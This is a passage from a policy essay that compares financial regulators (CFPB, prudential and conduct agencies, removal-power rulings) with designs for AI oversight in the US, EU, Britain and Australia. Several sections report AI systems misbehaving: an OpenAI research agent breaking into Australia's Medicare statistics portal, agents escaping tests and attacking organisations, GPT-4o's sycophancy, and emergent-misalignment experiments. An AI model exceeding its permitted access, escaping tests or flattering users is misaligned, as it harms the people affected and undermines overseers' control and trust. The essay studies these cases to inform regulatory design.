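The one new enforcement action was against Synapse, a bankrupt financial technology company that could not account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits. The bureau fined it $1, but even a token fine lets the bureau compensate victims from a fund of penalties paid by other companies. The bureau's decision in July 2025 to cancel an order against Navy Federal Credit Union is harder to defend. The 2024 order required the credit union to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees to members, many of them soldiers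 and veterans, and Navy Federal has not paid the refunds.

The bureau said its changes would reduce the burden on companies and keep it within its legal authority. It also said it would leave more work to the states, but it has not named the firms it plans to leave to them, and it has stopped conducting joint examinations with state regulators. It did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision. According to Bracken (2026), in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, it also did not explain how it maintains its complaint data, which its general counsel called a "non-existent issue".

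### Did separation make the bureau an easy target?

One explanation is that separation made consumer protection easy to attack. The bureau had one director, one source of funding and a famous name that its opponents could campaign against. It also did little that the financial industry would miss, and many of the companies it supervised were probably relieved when it stopped work. Banks would have protested if the OCC or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had stopped work for a month, because they need the OCC to grant their charters and the FDIC to insure their deposits.

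This may also explain why separate conduct regulators have been safer elsewhere. In Britain and Australia, conduct regulators license firms as well as police them, so a company cannot sell financial advice without their approval. A consumer AI regulator that also approved products would have more support in the industry, but it would probably face more pressure to approve them.

The other explanation is that a merged agency would have lost the same work with less publicity. Before 2010 the Federal Reserve left its main power over abusive mortgages largely unused for years, without closing anything. Similarly, in July 2025 the OCC needed only one bulletin to tell its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, where lending policies appear neutral but disadvantage, say, black borrowers. If the head of a merged agency had moved 400 consumer examiners to other duties, there might have been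 no closure for a union to challenge in court, and GAO might not have had such clear figures to report.

I think the second explanation better accounts for why the work stopped, because a president who opposed the work could have appointed the head of either kind of agency, though the first better accounts for why so much of it stopped at once.

The duties that Congress had spelled out in detail survived best. Dodd-Frank requires a complaints unit with a telephone number, a website and a database, and most of the unit's staff were back at work within a month. The act also requires the bureau to supervise lenders but sets no minimum number of examinations, and that work shrank the most. Brown and Silberman suggest that Congress set a minimum. An AI law could likewise require a regulator to test every model above a certain size and publish a summary within 30 days. This would make it hard for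 a reluctant director to avoid testing altogether, though the tests could still be shallow.

Unlike the Dutch and Australian arrangements, Dodd-Frank also has a remedy for an inactive regulator. A prudential regulator can recommend that the bureau take action against a large bank, and bring the case itself if the bureau has not done so within 120 days. This was little help in 2025, because the same president chose the leaders of both the bureau and the prudential regulators. State officials had more reason to step in. After the bureau dropped its cases against Capital One and the operator of the payment service Zelle, New York's attorney general filed similar ones. States could also pursue a company over a harmful chatbot, but few could test whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen.

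### The prudential regulators

The prudential regulators lost staff too, but the cuts were smaller than the 87 per cent proposed for the consumer regulator. In 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about a fifth of its workforce, and the Federal Reserve announced it would shrink its supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Regulators also relaxed a capital requirement for the largest banks.

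Policy on systemic risk has also shifted with elections. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a nonbank company as a danger to the financial system, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital in 2013 and 2014. By October 2018 none of the four was still designated, since MetLife had won in court and the council had released the others. The council made new designations harder in 2019 and easier again in 2023. In December 2025 Bessent, its chairman, said it should pay more attention to economic growth and burdensome rules. The council appears to have designated no nonbank company since 2014.

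A systemic AI regulator that designated the most important developers, as Mehta proposes, could go through the same cycle, and its retreat would be harder to notice. The CFPB's own reports show the $80 million that went unpaid when it canceled a refund, whereas a decision not to designate a company has no obvious victim until something goes wrong.

### What the Supreme Court changed

The commission Warren originally proposed might once have been a safer design than a bureau with one director. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had let Congress protect the members of many regulatory commissions from dismissal over policy. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter,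 sued.

Slaughter lost on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Six of the nine justices overruled what was left of the 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the FTC makes binding rules, enforces them through its own proceedings, and sues companies on behalf of the United States. He reasoned that these are executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses them.

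The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court ruled by five votes to four that a president needs a substantial reason to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, and must first give the governor notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on a tradition of shielding national banks from politics, dating back to the country's founders. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests that the Federal Reserve may be the only such exception.

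The president cannot easily dismiss the leaders of the Federal Reserve, the main agency responsible for financial stability, but can easily dismiss those of the consumer bureau. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes, however, that the justices left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve can use while keeping this protection. Bank supervision is less closely related to the founders' national banks than setting interest rates is. Congress therefore probably could not protect a systemic AI regulator just by housing it inside the Federal Reserve.

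An AI regulator that could fine developers or block the release of a model would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders whether Congress created one agency or two, and whether each had a single head or a bipartisan board. This weakens Taylor's argument that separation brings conflicts into the open, because a regulator the president can fire may prefer to keep quiet. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss an AI commission's members without good cause, though no court would enforce the promise.

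Roberts distinguished executive powers from purely investigative ones that help Congress do its work. Congress might therefore be able to protect an office that tested AI models and reported the results, and leave another agency to decide whether to block a release. The president could dismiss the head of the agency that blocks releases but could not stop the testing office from telling Congress that a model had failed. It is less clear whether the testing office could force a developer to hand over a model without using executive power.

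According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a president can directly remove officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. If a president cannot, the heads of a joint AI agency's two divisions might be better protected from removal than the head of the agency. But the president could still appoint an agency head who was willing to dismiss them.

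Making a director easy to dismiss can also help a regulator recover, because a new president can replace a hostile one on the first day, but staff take much longer to replace. As of January 2026, the CFPB had done nothing to train and certify new examiners since the stop-work orders. An AI regulator would find it even harder to rebuild, because the testers it lost could earn far more at the companies they used to test.

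## Do catastrophic and everyday AI harms divide the way financial harms do?

Two financial regulators can supervise the same bank because keeping it solvent and making it treat customers fairly are different jobs. Catastrophic and everyday AI harms differ most obviously in size, but a difference in size does not by itself mean that preventing them takes different work. If one flaw in a model can cause both, two regulators may investigate it separately. The case for two regulators is stronger if the harms arise in different companies and need different remedies.

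*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), written for the OECD, compares finance with digital markets in general. It draws on eighteen case studies (LSE, *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment*, 2026) and identifies six difficulties for regulators: they know less than the firms they supervise, miss risks that build up across a system, adapt slowly, step in after early choices have become hard to reverse, struggle to make rules effective, and find it hard to co-operate across borders. Paech and Cohen see strong parallels between the two fields, but think that fast-moving technology, opaque algorithms and companies that span several industries make these difficulties worse in digital markets. None of the six is about whether to have one regulator or two, so that question needs a closer comparison.

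### Whom the regulators supervise

Britain's prudential regulator supervises well over a thousand banks, insurers and large investment firms. Its conduct regulator covers all of those and tens of thousands of smaller firms. The difference in numbers would be more extreme in AI regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, while almost any employer, landlord or clinic can be a deployer.

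Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate those few developers as whole companies, as American law already does with banks and insurers. The usual alternative is to regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 set this threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Some dangers also come from a company rather than from any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. A threshold based on a company's yearly research spending would avoid both problems, although it would miss a small group that stole or downloaded a powerful model.

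Their proposal leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces, and they point out that identity fraud is already illegal. A government that followed their advice would therefore have one set of rules for a handful of companies and other rules for everyone else, and this split is the part of the financial model that fits AI best.

The financial model still fits AI imperfectly, because frontier developers supply the models that other companies deploy. If a mortgage broker lies to a customer, the customer's bank usually had nothing to do with it, but if a clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the developer's training, the clinic's instructions, or both. A consumer AI regulator would often need evidence from a company that the systemic AI regulator also supervised.

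### What goes wrong and how it spreads

A prudential regulator can find many signs of trouble in a bank's accounts, but an AI developer could be financially healthy even as its model helps someone make a pathogen. A systemic AI regulator would have to look for weak safeguards, stolen models and systems that acquired unintended aims in training, none of which appear in a company's accounts.

AI developers' owners also have less at stake than banks' owners, relative to the damage their companies could cause. A bank's shareholders lose their money before its depositors do, so they have some reason to want caution. If an AI developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of that amount, and strangers would bear the rest. Banks can also push losses onto the public, but mostly in a crisis, and they pay for their everyday bad loans themselves.

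In finance, systemic risk typically passes from firm to firm. One bank fails to repay another, which sells assets to raise cash, and the falling prices hurt a third. Regulators could not see much of this before 2008. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, recalls that they had almost no view of about $60 trillion of bank-like business. He concludes that governments must create reporting duties before they need the information. The lesson also applies well to AI models that developers use only inside their own companies.

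A pathogen, however, spreads from person to person, so it can cause widespread harm even if only one developer fails. Tracking links between firms is a large part of a systemic-risk supervisor's job in finance, but it would do little to prevent a biological attack.

Some everyday harms, by contrast, spread through a shared system. Suppose a qualified woman applies for ten jobs, and each employer uses a different program with a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same program and it gives the same result each time, the chance is 30 per cent. Paech reports a similar fear among financial regulators that firms relying on the same few models will all buy or sell at once.

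A consumer AI regulator that handled complaints one employer at a time could miss this. It would need someone to track which models were spreading through the economy, and a systemic AI regulator would probably want the same information for its own reasons.

### Borrowing the tools

Mehta's plan for AI takes its buffers and tiers from bank regulation, but several tools that make bank failures bearable are much less useful when the harm is irreversible.

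| Tool | What it does in finance | What it could do for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Absorbs losses before depositors lose money | Extra testing can make an accident less likely, but absorbs none of the damage |
| Deposit insurance | Repays savers, and so gives them less reason to join a run | A fund could compensate some victims, but its existence would not stop an attack |
| Orderly closure | Keeps a failed bank's essential services going while the authorities sell it or wind it down | A regulator could have a model switched off, but could not recall stolen or downloaded copies |
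| Vetting of managers | Keeps dishonest or incompetent people out of senior jobs | Much the same |
| Refund orders | Return money to customers whom a firm cheated | Work for fraud and overcharging, but not for a death |

A financial firm's capital covers a loss whatever caused it, but extra testing of an AI model helps only with the dangers testers thought to look for.

Planning for closure applies better to AI. Paech contrasts the chaotic handling of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when officials had procedures ready. They still had to improvise somewhat, invoking an emergency exception to protect deposits above the usual $250,000 limit. An AI regulator could similarly decide in advance who may order a model offline and what a hospital that depends on it would use instead.

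Closing an AI developer could also create a danger that closing a bank does not. A liquidator normally tries to get the best price for a bankrupt company's assets, and an AI developer's most valuable asset might be a model that could help people build weapons. The law would have to specify who could buy the model and who would guard it until the sale.

Financial regulators can also learn from failures. Australia's prudential regulator became stricter after the insurer HIH collapsed, and Britain improved its supervision of insurers after Equitable Life. A systemic AI regulator might not get the chance to improve after its first disaster, so it would have to learn from near misses. Trial and error is tolerable for many everyday harms. A regulator can allow a new shopping assistant onto the market, watch the complaints, and order refunds if the assistant overcharges people.

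This is a good reason for two sets of rules, one relying on tests before release and the other relying more on remedies afterwards. But some everyday harms, such as a leaked diagnosis or a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, are as permanent for the victim as any catastrophe. A consumer AI regulator would therefore also need some power to act in advance.

### The conflict over profit

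A prudential regulator has an interest in a bank's profits, because the profits a bank keeps become capital. Suppose a weak bank needs £1.2 billion of new capital and earns £600 million a year, £200 million of it from selling customers insurance they don't need. If it keeps all its profits, it will be safe in two years. If the conduct regulator stops the insurance sales, it will take three. A prudential regulator that also oversaw conduct would be tempted to let the sales continue for a while. The Dutch central bank faced a similar problem at DSB, where stricter consumer rules threatened the bank's main source of income.

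A systemic AI regulator has no comparable reason to want developers to make money. A court order to refund $1 billion to subscribers would not make a developer's models any more able to help a terrorist. The regulator would still have some interest in the developer's finances, because a company short of cash might dismiss its safety staff or rush out a product. But it could insist on safety tests and leave the company to find the money, whereas a prudential regulator cannot treat a bank's finances as a side issue.

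One of the main justifications for twin peaks is therefore much weaker for AI. Other conflicts partly replace it.

The clearest conflict is between secrecy and disclosure. Regulators can often resolve it by having a flaw repaired before they publish the details, but the conflict lasts longer if nobody knows how to repair the flaw and millions of people keep using the product.

The two objectives can also conflict over safeguards. Suppose a developer's filter blocks nearly every request for help with a pathogen but also refuses 1 per cent of harmless medical questions. If people ask 10 million such harmless questions a month, the filter refuses 100,000 of them. A systemic AI regulator might consider that acceptable, while a consumer AI regulator would receive complaints from nurses and worried parents.

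The last conflict is over staff and attention. It is milder than the conflict over profit because a legislature can ease it with more money. It still leaves a case for two regulators, but that case rests more on the risk that a single regulator would neglect one of its jobs than on any incompatibility between them.

### Agreeing on an aim

Paech sees another difference between the two fields. After 2008, he writes, financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability. Digital regulators have no such shared aim, because governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and better technical standards will not settle those disagreements. He would have countries bind themselves to co-operate where their interests match, accept differences elsewhere, and attach conditions to market access to keep some hold over foreign companies.

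His point is mainly about relations between governments, but it is also relevant to how one country divides the work. Governments that disagree about hate speech and data protection might still agree that no model should explain how to make a nerve agent. Preventing catastrophes could then be the goal of a systemic AI regulator, as financial stability is the goal of a prudential one. The systemic regulator might also work more easily with its foreign counterparts if it stayed out of disputes about speech. The consumer AI regulator would have to deal with most of the political disputes.

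This is a decent argument for two regulators, though governments may agree on little beyond the aim. Two governments can both want to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree completely about how likely one is, or how much innovation to give up to prevent it. Banking supervisors had also just lived through a crisis that made the danger hard to dispute.

### One cause, two kinds of harm

Some everyday failures come from the same weaknesses in training that worry people who study catastrophic risks. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become excessively flattering. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

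OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and reinforcing the behaviour that scores well. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. A few expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and a small trial with users went well, so it released the update.

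A consumer AI regulator would care because flattery can hurt someone in a mental-health crisis. A systemic AI regulator would care that a developer had accidentally trained its model to please people instead of helping them, and that its checks had not stopped the release. A more capable model with the same fault might give its overseers a favorable report on a safety test because they liked good news. The episode does not show that flattery leads to catastrophe, but both regulators would have needed to examine the same scores and release decision.

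Experiments provide more direct evidence of a link. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers expressed harmful aims or gave dangerous advice, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent.

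A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in training examples where the user asked for it for a security class. The researchers therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the code made the difference.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect with training material closer to everyday harm. When they trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports, up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A consumer AI regulator that caught a chatbot giving harmful medical advice might therefore have found a symptom of a broader fault. It would need to recognise that possibility and have someone to report it to.

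These experiments are limited evidence about real products. The researchers deliberately trained the models on bad material and mostly measured their written answers to questions, not what an agent would do with access to a company's computers. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. The experiments make shared causes plausible but do not show how often everyday complaints have a shared cause.

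Many everyday harms have nothing to do with the developer. Suppose an employer tells a program to reject every applicant with a gap of more than six months in their work history. The program does so and screens out large numbers of mothers. No test of the underlying model would find a fault, because there isn't one. To prove discrimination, a regulator would need the employer's instructions and its hiring records.

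This suggests dividing oversight between developers and the organisations that use their models, rather than between catastrophic and everyday harms. One regulator could oversee developers and their models, including both models that flatter users and models that could help someone make a pathogen. Other regulators could oversee the organisations that use the models. The model regulator might still neglect one of its two jobs for the other, but it would not need to investigate thousands of employers. This division would be hardest to apply to companies such as OpenAI, which both build models and sell chatbots to the public.

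### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how much can depend on how people classify a failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, running inside the company without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time, and took both public and non-public data.

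OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

The incident was a small privacy breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. The stolen information has since become public, and it is unclear whether the incident broke any Australian law (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious (Information Age, *Australia plots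 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

The incident was much worse as a sign of weak control, because an agent with an ordinary research task had broken into a government computer system and its developer took up to eight weeks to find out.

Suppose Australia had already had two AI regulators, and OpenAI had reported the breach to the consumer one. A caseworker would have asked whether the agent had taken anybody's personal details, learned that it apparently had not, and probably moved on to something more urgent. There would have been many other cases to handle, because White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that complaints to Australia's privacy regulator rose by 60 per cent in a year. The systemic AI regulator would have heard about the agent only if the caseworker had recognised the significance of the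 case.

Each of Australia's financial regulators must tell the other when it suspects a breach of a law the other enforces. The same duty might not have helped the two AI regulators here, because it was unclear whether anyone had broken a law. They would have needed a duty to pass on any report of an AI system acting without permission, however little harm it did.

If OpenAI had instead reported to the systemic AI regulator, engineers could have asked why the agent had so few safeguards and so much access. Someone would still have had to check the company's assurance about personal information. The consumer AI regulator would be the natural choice, provided the systemic regulator was willing to share a report that described a security hole.

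A single regulator would have given OpenAI one place to report, and one team could have investigated both the data and the agent. It would also have removed the risk that a case closed by one agency never reached the other. But it could still have sent the report to its privacy staff and left it there. Warnings can move slowly even after they reach the government, as the news did when it took nine days to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office.

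OpenAI made the first mistake in classification. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and so contacted their technical counterparts. He accepted that they should have gone directly to government officials. A reporting rule that specified the type of event and the office to contact would have helped, whether that office belonged to one regulator or two.

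The Australian government now plans something close to this. It has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). One is to consider making companies report "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a fixed time, which would cover an agent that broke into a system but took no personal information. Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could fine frontier developers, with legislation to follow in 2027.

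Two of the review's recommendations may work against each other. The review suggests exploring legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, and considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. A developer that fears prosecution will be slower to report a near miss unless the protection is very clear.

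Secrecy was also a problem, even though no AI regulator existed yet. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The tabled documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Officials had reason to fix the Medicare website before disclosing what had happened to it, despite the public's interest in knowing.

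### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If they are right, a joint regulator might follow the public's attention towards catastrophes and neglect fraud and discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

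In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks concerned them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more than existential risks did.

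This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, but it does not show that an agency can take on a second job without neglecting the first. Survey participants can easily worry about two things at once, whereas an agency that moves ten engineers to biological testing has ten fewer for everything else. The experiments also measured how people reacted to a few headlines, and years of campaigning may affect legislators and the officials they appoint differently.

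The finding that people care more about immediate harms is more useful for designing an agency, and it fits Michael Taylor's prediction about joint regulators in finance. If AI regulators respond to public concern, their work on catastrophic risks is more likely to suffer than their work on everyday harms, at least until something goes badly wrong.

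## How AI oversight is divided in 2026

The European Union, Britain and the United States all have specialists who study the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, and all leave most everyday harms to other officials. They arrived at this division by adding testing offices to the regulators they already had, not by copying financial regulation. The EU's office can order a model off the market, whereas the British and American ones mostly depend on developers to co-operate.

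### One European law, many enforcers

The EU's AI Act covers both catastrophic and everyday harms but divides enforcement between EU and national authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that make general-purpose models. Makers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and reduce "systemic risks". In the act, this phrase is closer to catastrophic harm, including help with biological weapons and loss of control, than to its meaning in finance, where it refers to trouble spreading between firms. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as programs that rank job applicants.

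The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how they escalate. If the office suspects that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, for example, it can demand the developer's documents and test results. If those aren't enough, it can have independent experts evaluate the model, with access to the source code. It can then require better safeguards or, in the worst case, make the developer withdraw the model. The developer can end the matter earlier by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

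The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Kenneth Hayne criticised Australia's conduct regulator for a similar preference. But that regulator had negotiated for years with banks whose misconduct it already knew about, while the AI Office has been in its role for only a few months.

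The rules on everyday harms have been slower to take effect. Under the original timetable, strict duties for "high-risk" systems would also have applied from 2 August 2026. The maker of a hiring program would have had to check its data for bias, document how the program worked, and let a person override it. Six days before the deadline, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

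The text of the amendments on EUR-Lex lists late technical standards and late national authorities as the reasons. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both types the law requires, twelve had partly complied, and six had named none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the act. Countries that have appointed authorities often divide the work among many bodies. Ireland designated about 15, Euronews (2025) reported, and the law firm CMS puts the EU total at around 2,000 (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). Most of these bodies presumably have other duties already.

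National authorities gained enforcement powers in August (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026), but only countries that have set up an authority can use them.

### Has the catastrophic half moved faster?

Going by the dates alone, enforcement against the makers of the most dangerous models is at least 16 months ahead of enforcement against high-risk uses. This looks like the opposite of Michael Taylor's prediction that consumer protection would crowd out work on financial stability, but he was writing about the attention of a single agency. The European delay has more to do with the number of regulators and companies involved. The Commission needed one office to supervise a small group of developers, while 27 governments had to find staff who could supervise many thousands of companies under the rules on everyday uses. A central EU regulator for consumer AI might have been ready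 on time.

People still have some protection during the delay. If a hiring program rejects a woman, she can rely on equality and data protection law, but she first has to suspect that something was wrong. The postponed duties matter because they would have made the company look for bias before she applied.

European lawmakers also moved quickly on one everyday harm. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X over its AI tool Grok, under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Manipulated sexual images, and possibly child sexual abuse material, had appeared on X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate such material, with effect from 2 December 2026. British insurance supervision improved in much the same way after Equitable Life, when a scandal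 got the regulator's attention and less visible problems were left for later.

X had signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company's promises about catastrophic risks are evidently a poor guide to how well it will manage everyday ones.

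### Who supervises ChatGPT?

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a large share of everyday oversight. The office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. It has similar authority over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions are mainly in fields that already have their own supervisors.

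OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, so the AI Office supervises both. A clinic that builds an appointment assistant on the same model answers to a national authority. This roughly divides oversight between developers and deployers, which makes sense if a single flaw in training can cause both catastrophic and everyday harms. The same officials can test whether a model will help with weapons and examine why it flatters people in distress.

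It also turns the AI Office into a joint regulator for the largest developers, though the office has few people for the job. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph thinks the added responsibilities will worsen the shortage, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If many ChatGPT users complain, the office will have to choose between answering them and testing for dangers that have not yet appeared.

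Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI has urged the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She warned in Soares against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot".

Under the amended law, a national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system that only the office supervises, and the office must reply within four months with either its plans or its reasons for not acting. An authority that finds the reply unconvincing cannot bring a case itself, whereas American bank regulators can do so if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not act on their recommendation.

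Another rule restricts the use of evidence within the Commission itself. If its online-platform staff are investigating sexual images and find a memo showing that a developer skipped its safety tests, they may exchange views with the AI Office. But under the recitals published on EUR-Lex, information from a Digital Services Act case can support enforcement of the AI Act only if the company agrees. The AI Office could presumably use its own powers to request the memo, but only if someone had told it what to request. A legislature can thus easily prevent colleagues within one regulator from pooling what they know, although supporters of a single regulator often assume that they can.

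### The first test

The AI Office's first big cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October. Lawyers were already disputing whether the act applied, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

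*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations may follow in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked questions and is assessing the replies.

The legal dispute is over the act's exemption for research. Both escapes happened during testing, so the companies may be able to argue that the act did not cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the companies win, the AI Office will have little power over models that run only inside the company that built them, the models Mehta's proposal was meant to cover.

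Even a successful case would be limited evidence that the office works well, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents themselves. A regulator for catastrophic harms also needs to find dangers that nobody has reported.

### Britain's experts and Britain's powers

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute now concentrates on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the use of AI for crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud is an everyday harm, so this division doesn't quite follow the line between catastrophic and everyday harms. The government kept the problems that looked like security matters rather than disputes about fairness or speech.

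The institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models with developers' permission, often before release. It cannot fine a developer, demand access to a model or delay a launch.

Regulators with much stronger powers handle everyday harms. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act, and opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. Other agencies deal with privacy, discrimination and unfair trading. Even with several regulators, a gap remained because the Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot.

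The institute is not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where four of these regulators meet. If its testers found that a popular chatbot encouraged self-harm, they could tell Ofcom, but that would depend on goodwill. It would be worse if they concluded that a model could help someone make a nerve agent and the developer released it anyway, because no British regulator would clearly be responsible for stopping it. The Dutch conduct regulator was in a similar position with DSB Bank when it had good reasons to want the chairman replaced but no power to do it.

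### The American federal government

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. It too tests models by agreement with their developers. By mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not published the framework for the pre-release reviews in June's Executive Order 14409. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read the framework, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question clearly matters to Britain's institute. Some of the tests may need to be secret, but it is hard to see why the list of who must take them should be. The separate order to set up an industry body has stalled.

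The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal agency for everyday AI harms, because it can act against almost any unfair or deceptive business practice. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect the children who use them. But in December 2025, after the White House had told it to look for orders that burdened AI, it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which would normally handle AI in lending and payments, is much diminished.

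State attorneys general cover much of what is left, and the White House wants to write that division into law. Its March 2026 framework for Congress would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could not regulate the development of AI, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Federal officials would be responsible for catastrophic harms and the fifty states for most everyday ones. One advantage over having two federal agencies is that a president who wanted to weaken consumer protection could not dismiss the state officials in charge of it.

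### Bills in Congress

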